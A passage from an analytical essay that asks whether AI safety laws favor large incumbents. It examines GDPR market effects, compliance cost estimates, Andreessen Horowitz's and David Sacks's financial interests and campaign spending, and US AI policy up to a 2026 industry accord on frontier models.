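*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics before and after the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. A week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, so a standard index of market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. Both overall changes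 had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

Small app developers seem to have suffered more. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared venture investment in Europe with investment in the United States. After the GDPR took effect, European technology startups raised money less often and raised less each time. The comparison rules out a worldwide slump as the cause, but not another problem specific to Europe.

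These studies support Vance's view that a well-meant rule can favor the largest companies, at least for a time. But they are a poor guide to frontier AI laws because the GDPR had no general exemption for small companies. An app developer with two employees had to comply with most of it, like the startup in the first example that spends 20 percent of its revenue on compliance. A company that small is very unlikely to train a model with 10^26 operations.

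The GDPR is a better guide to AI laws that regulate ordinary businesses. Thierer (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, quotes Colorado's governor, who signed a broad AI law that year despite fearing "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI". Thierer also warned that premature overregulation could "decimate" smaller AI firms and open-source developers. He did not estimate the damage, but his warning is much more plausible for a law like Colorado's than for one that covers only models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

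One effect of the GDPR could recur even with a high threshold. Websites themselves dropped the small vendors, perhaps because they trusted Google to comply and did not want to be liable for a company they knew less about. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might prefer a lab with an independent audit to a startup that is exempt from one. The audits that Illinois requires from 2028 could then help large developers win customers, and startups might have to pay for audits that the law does not require of them. That would hurt competition, but the hospital's choice might be sensible if the audits were good.

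### Estimates of what AI laws cost

Published estimates vary widely, and most come from people or groups that have taken a side in the debate. In 2021 the European Commission, relying on a study it had commissioned, estimated that supplying a typical high-risk AI system under its proposed AI Act would cost an extra €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, used the same study to argue that a company with €10 million in revenue could pay up to €400,000.

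The difference between the two estimates came mostly from the cost of a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to check its own work. The think tank assumed that a small company would have to build one from scratch. That may be right for a young startup, but an established maker of medical devices would already have one. The Commission's lower figure therefore understates the burden on some of the companies the capture argument is about.

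In a proposed rule of September 2024, the Commerce Department estimated that companies would spend a total of about 5,000 hours a year on the reports required by Biden's order, and that no more than 15 companies would have to file them. If 15 did, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly $67,000 at $200 an hour. An agency has an incentive to underestimate the cost of its own rule, but even ten times $67,000 would be less than the $1 million assumed at the start of this section.

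There is less information about what the state laws would cost. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 doesn't estimate developers' costs. a16z says that Little Tech "cannot absorb compliance costs the way large incumbents can", which is true in general, but it gives no figure.

California's law has applied for only nine months, and the other two have not taken effect. No one has yet measured an effect on small or open-weight developers, but this is only weak evidence that there is none. California's first public summary of safety incidents is due in January 2027, but it does not have to cover competition. Researchers may never be able to repeat the GDPR studies for these laws, because so few companies train models this large. They will probably have to rely on individual cases, such as a startup that stops a training run just short of 10^26 operations or an American developer that keeps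 its weights private because of the law.

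## The accusers' own interests and their record in office

Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in both what it calls Little Tech and what it calls Big Tech. In April 2023, a month before Altman proposed licensing, TechCrunch reported that the firm was buying shares in OpenAI. The firm led a funding round for the French developer Mistral that December, and xAI listed it among the main investors in a $6 billion round in May 2024. Andreessen had sat on Meta's board since 2008.

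Licensing that kept rivals out would have raised the value of the firm's OpenAI shares but hurt most of its smaller AI companies. The OpenAI stake therefore makes the firm's opposition to licensing a little more credible, although it may simply have had more money in the startups. The firm had no such conflict of interests over open models. Andreessen was a director of Meta when he defended its Llama 2 model, and restrictions on open models would have hurt both Meta and the startups that built on them.

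### Campaign money

The media scholar Dave Karpf wrote in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024) that the firm had put nearly $50 million into political action committees since December 2023. The firm was campaigning against SB 1047 during this period, but most of its election money went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. Fairshake spent $10 million against Representative Katie Porter and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman in their primaries.

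That changed in August 2025, when Andreessen Horowitz and several OpenAI figures and investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC for candidates who favor light regulation of AI. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) put its starting funds at $100 million. In its federal filing for 2025, the main committee reported raising $50.3 million directly, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million between them.

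Two years after Andreessen warned of AI chief executives who wanted a cartel, he and OpenAI's president were paying for the same campaign. OpenAI's lobbying position had changed, so Andreessen could say that the company now agreed with him. But the alliance makes it harder to describe the dispute as startups against incumbents.

The network's best-known victory has the same problem. The network spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a June 2026 Democratic primary for Congress, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The act now puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so OpenAI had much more reason to oppose it than a startup did. Andreessen Horowitz, however, had a separate objection about open-source developers.

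Public First, a rival network allied with Anthropic that wants stricter rules, spent $15 million supporting Bores and more than $63 million on the midterms as a whole, compared with at least $54 million from Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Sacks was right that Anthropic was trying to influence AI law, but his own allies were doing the same with similar sums.

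Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept analysis cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. In 2024 Cruz demanded to know who was paying for AI policy advice in Washington, and voters have as much reason to want to know who is paying for campaign advertisements.

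*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 cycle, mainly to Republicans. What the money achieved is less clear. Forty-one of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won seats in Congress, but many of those seats were safe. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the crypto and AI money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Andreessen Horowitz's lobbying on state laws is better evidence of the firm's influence on policy than its campaign spending.

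### Karpf's criticism and the statement with Microsoft

Karpf published his essay within days of the Little Tech Agenda. He described the firm's partners as financial managers who want whatever raises the value of their portfolio. By his account, they want crypto to regulate itself because they own crypto companies, and they want the government to leave AI alone because they own AI startups. He did not consider them libertarians, because they also want federal contracts for their companies. He argued that they oppose Big Tech only where it competes with their startups, and that they are happy for it to buy those startups.

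This explains the Agenda's odd complaint about blocked acquisitions better than the Agenda does. But it can't show that compliance costs are harmless to startups, since an investor can be right about what would damage his investments. Karpf also overreached when he wrote that the firm opposes an FTC that prevents outright fraud, because the firm's own plan for AI relies on prosecuting fraud. He expected the firm to replace "Little Tech" with another slogan before 2026, but Andreessen was still using it in November 2025.

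On 1 November 2024, four days before the election, Andreessen and Horowitz published a joint statement, *AI for Startups*, with Satya Nadella and Brad Smith, the chief executive and the president of Microsoft (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). It was not a reply to Karpf, but it contains the firm's answer to his main charge. *AI for Startups* says that "Little Tech and Big Tech can work successfully together", and that policies good for startups would also serve the country's economy and security.

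In May 2023, Microsoft had proposed licenses for advanced models and data centers. In its joint statement with Andreessen Horowitz, it said that regulation should focus on how people apply and misuse technology, and that governments should adopt a rule only if its benefits outweigh its costs, including the burden on startups. It also endorsed protection for open-source models. Either Andreessen Horowitz had moved a large incumbent much closer to its own position, or Microsoft had decided for its own reasons that it no longer wanted licensing.

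Either way, the statement doesn't fit the Agenda's account of incumbents blocking newer competitors. It never mentions antitrust. It asks for copyright law to let AI developers train on published work, which Microsoft and the startups both wanted. It also says "only a Big Tech company" of Microsoft's size can afford large-scale computing infrastructure, and promises startups access to it. That arrangement makes the startups Microsoft's customers, but as in Anthropic's case, this doesn't mean Microsoft wants them as competitors.

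### Sacks's investments and waivers

Sacks joined the administration as a special government employee, a status for temporary staff who may work up to 130 days a year and keep an outside job. He remained a general partner at Craft Ventures. Federal law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so the White House gave him waivers. The first, from March 2025, covered general policy on digital assets and is quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. A later waiver covered AI.

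Fortune (2025) reported that he and Craft sold about $200 million in crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own, but that he kept stakes in the crypto companies BitGo and Lightning Labs, worth about 2.5 and 1.1 percent of his total assets. A White House memo in June said that he was selling his holdings in xAI, Meta and other leading AI companies (Axios, 2025).

The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) counted 708 technology investments in David Sacks's disclosures, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called his waivers "sham ethics waivers" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

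Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money because he had to sell promising investments to take it. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments. Both points deserve some weight, but he sold his investment in xAI and kept those in hundreds of smaller companies, so he still had an interest in the policy he was recommending, light regulation of startups. He may have held that view anyway, since he had argued against licensing long before he had a government post.

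Congress also had trouble checking whether he had stayed within the rules. On the administration's 167th business day, Elizabeth Warren and seven other members wrote to ask how many days he had worked (Senator Warren's office, 2025). According to Craft, he divided his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days on which he did the job.

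By the standard Sacks applied to Anthropic, motive and opportunity are not enough to prove regulatory capture against him. An accuser would have to show that he pushed through a policy that helped his companies and left the public worse off. The Times's largest figure is for other companies' sales. It estimated that his work could bring companies such as Nvidia as much as $200 billion in new sales.

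The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips abroad, and Sacks urged senators to remove it from a defense bill, according to Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2025), in *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*. Sacks wanted other countries to build on American technology rather than Chinese, which is a serious argument for exports. But his effort also bears on the capture argument, because the act would have moved American startups waiting for chips ahead of foreign buyers, and the company that gained most from its removal was Nvidia, the dominant seller.

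In 2023, Altman was accused on Sacks's podcast of playing chess with regulators. After the Times report, Altman was among those who defended Sacks. "I am grateful we have him," he wrote, according to SpaceDaily.

In March 2026 Trump made Sacks co-chair of a council of science and technology advisers whose members include Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. An official told Fox Business that Sacks would remain AI czar (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*), but he stepped down from that post the same month, according to *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. Trump now calls Jay Clayton the AI czar, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. Clayton is a former federal prosecutor who runs a new White House office called the Super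 Intelligence Force.

### Biden's order and open models

From January 2025, with Vance and Sacks in the administration and Cruz chairing the Senate Commerce Committee, the accusers could act on the argument.

Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office. The order's reporting requirement applied only to developers of the largest models, so they got the immediate relief. Startups got some protection against the broader rule that Andreessen said he feared would come later. But they also lost the order's instructions to agencies to promote competition in AI, address concentrated control of its key inputs and create opportunities for small businesses.

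The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did more for startups. It encouraged open-weight models, partly because a startup can use one without depending on a closed provider, and it left developers free to decide whether to release their models. It also proposed making computing power easier for startups and academics to buy. Some incumbents also gained, including Meta, which released open models, and Nvidia, which sold the chips to run them. Companies selling access to closed models had the most to lose, as they would under a policy based on the capture argument.

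Trump was continuing Biden's policy on open models, though, because Biden's Commerce Department had already recommended against restricting them in July 2024. The plan also added a requirement that frontier models federal agencies buy reflect "objective truth" and not ideological bias, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). Startups that want government contracts must meet it too.

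### Antitrust

The administration continued some antitrust enforcement against Big Tech. The Justice Department pursued its search monopoly case against Google, which it had filed in Trump's first term, and asked the court to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The judge refused to order the sale but barred exclusive distribution deals for Google's search engine and its Gemini chatbot. The FTC took Meta to trial over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and lost in November 2025. A government that only served incumbents would probably have settled both cases.

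It was more lenient on AI investments. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped an earlier demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. That June, Axios reported, Meta finalized a deal to pay around $15 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a startup that also labeled data for Google and OpenAI. Scale's investors could collect on their shares, but Meta's competitors now had to buy from a company that Meta half owned. Andreessen and Horowitz wanted the government to allow this kind of deal, and this one helped both a startup's owners and an incumbent.

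FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also made the capture argument, describing the labs' safety campaign as a moat against competitors, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter. The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that the FTC disclosed in September 2026 concerns how the companies contained their AI agents and what they told the public about incidents, not regulatory capture.

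### State laws

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered "onerous". Sacks had pressed for this after Congress refused to pass Cruz's ban. The month before the order, Andreessen had written that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer" and called federal legislation the biggest issue for Little Tech.

Michigan Public reports that OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the order for months. If state safety laws protected incumbents from startups, then OpenAI and Google, two of the largest incumbents, were lobbying against laws that protected them. They may have wanted to replace those laws with a federal law that suited them better, but the order did not contain one.

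Who benefits from ending a state AI law depends on the law. States had passed more than 100 such laws, most on deepfakes or disclosure, and many of these apply to companies of any size. Ending a broad law like Colorado's would help small companies most, relative to their revenue. Ending SB 53 would mainly help OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, because its full requirements apply only to large developers. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the Justice Department has to sue and win. Until then, a startup without a legal department still faces fifty legislatures and is less sure which of their laws will survive.

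Steve Bannon, who lobbied against the policy at Mar-a-Lago, said that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involved ten times more regulation than AI did. He objected to the lack of protection for the public, not to who would profit.

### Model reviews and the White House accord

In May 2026, Trump rejected a draft order on reviewing advanced AI models hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The version he signed on 2 June set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days and imposed no new mandatory rules, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR is a lobbying firm, and one of its managing directors used to be Vance's counsel. Cruz had treated such moves between government and industry as evidence of capture when former OpenAI staff made them.

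Because the review is voluntary, it can't keep a startup's model off the market. But the administration invited only selected companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, to be briefed on how it would work. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that other companies would find it hard to decide whether to take part if officials did not publish the details. Incumbents can gain an advantage from informal access to officials even when there is no rule to comply with.

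Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two newest models on national security grounds. Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes' warning. It could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, defended the administration. The directive hurt Anthropic, an incumbent, rather than favoring it. It also showed how much officials could do without a licensing law. The same treatment would have put a startup with a single product in far more danger.

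The accord of 29 September 2026 is the hardest part of the record to reconcile with the accusations of 2024. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that Zuckerberg proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it.

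The accord runs to 308 words. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four things it asks of a company that develops or deploys frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
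- a board committee that receives the reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write industry standards, and said it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time. AI Central argues that the signatories have written their own future regulation around teams and committees they already have, which open-weight developers and mid-sized competitors would have to build from scratch.

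That could happen, but it depends on a law that does not exist. The accord currently places no duty on startups, and a future law could exempt small developers, as SB 53 does. The more immediate danger is that the accord helps incumbents avoid binding rules. AI Central points out that it asks for less than the signatories had publicly demanded that month. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026) that it was "no substitute for hard law".

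Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, the reports about Zuckerberg would show deliberate action by the industry, which neither Vance nor Sacks had shown for Biden's order. Proving capture would still require evidence that the accord displaced a better rule. On 3 December officials and the companies set the first deadlines, with no penalty for missing them. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to aim for a first meeting of their board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

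Many founders were pleased. At Andreessen Horowitz events in San Francisco the following week, investors and founders said the hands-off approach would mean higher profits for companies building AI for defense and security, the Los Angeles Times reported.

### The accusers' defense

Those founders' reaction supports the accusers' main answer, which is that the policy they profit from is also good for small companies. An investor with hundreds of startups hears about compliance costs before legislators do, and Andreessen's portfolio does not refute his argument about startups. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's revenue does not refute its warnings about dangerous models.

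They can also say that incumbents were bound to gain from lighter regulation, since they are in the same industry as small firms, and that small firms gain most in proportion to their size. This is a sound defense of the effort against broad state laws, but not of the repeal of Biden's reporting requirement or of an attack on SB 53, because both rules already exempted startups from all or nearly all of their duties.

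Since the midterms, which gave Democrats control of Congress, Sacks has focused more on the threat of censorship. On the All-In episode of 7 November, he said it was "100%" certain that Democrats would push for AI legislation, and predicted a federal department that would hold back models until their developers addressed its complaints about disinformation.

Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reports that before the election the Republicans Cruz and John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, were working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the government block the release of models it considers unsafe. Those decisions could be challenged in federal court. In 2024 Cruz had attacked Biden's order as regulatory capture, although it gave the government no power to block a model.
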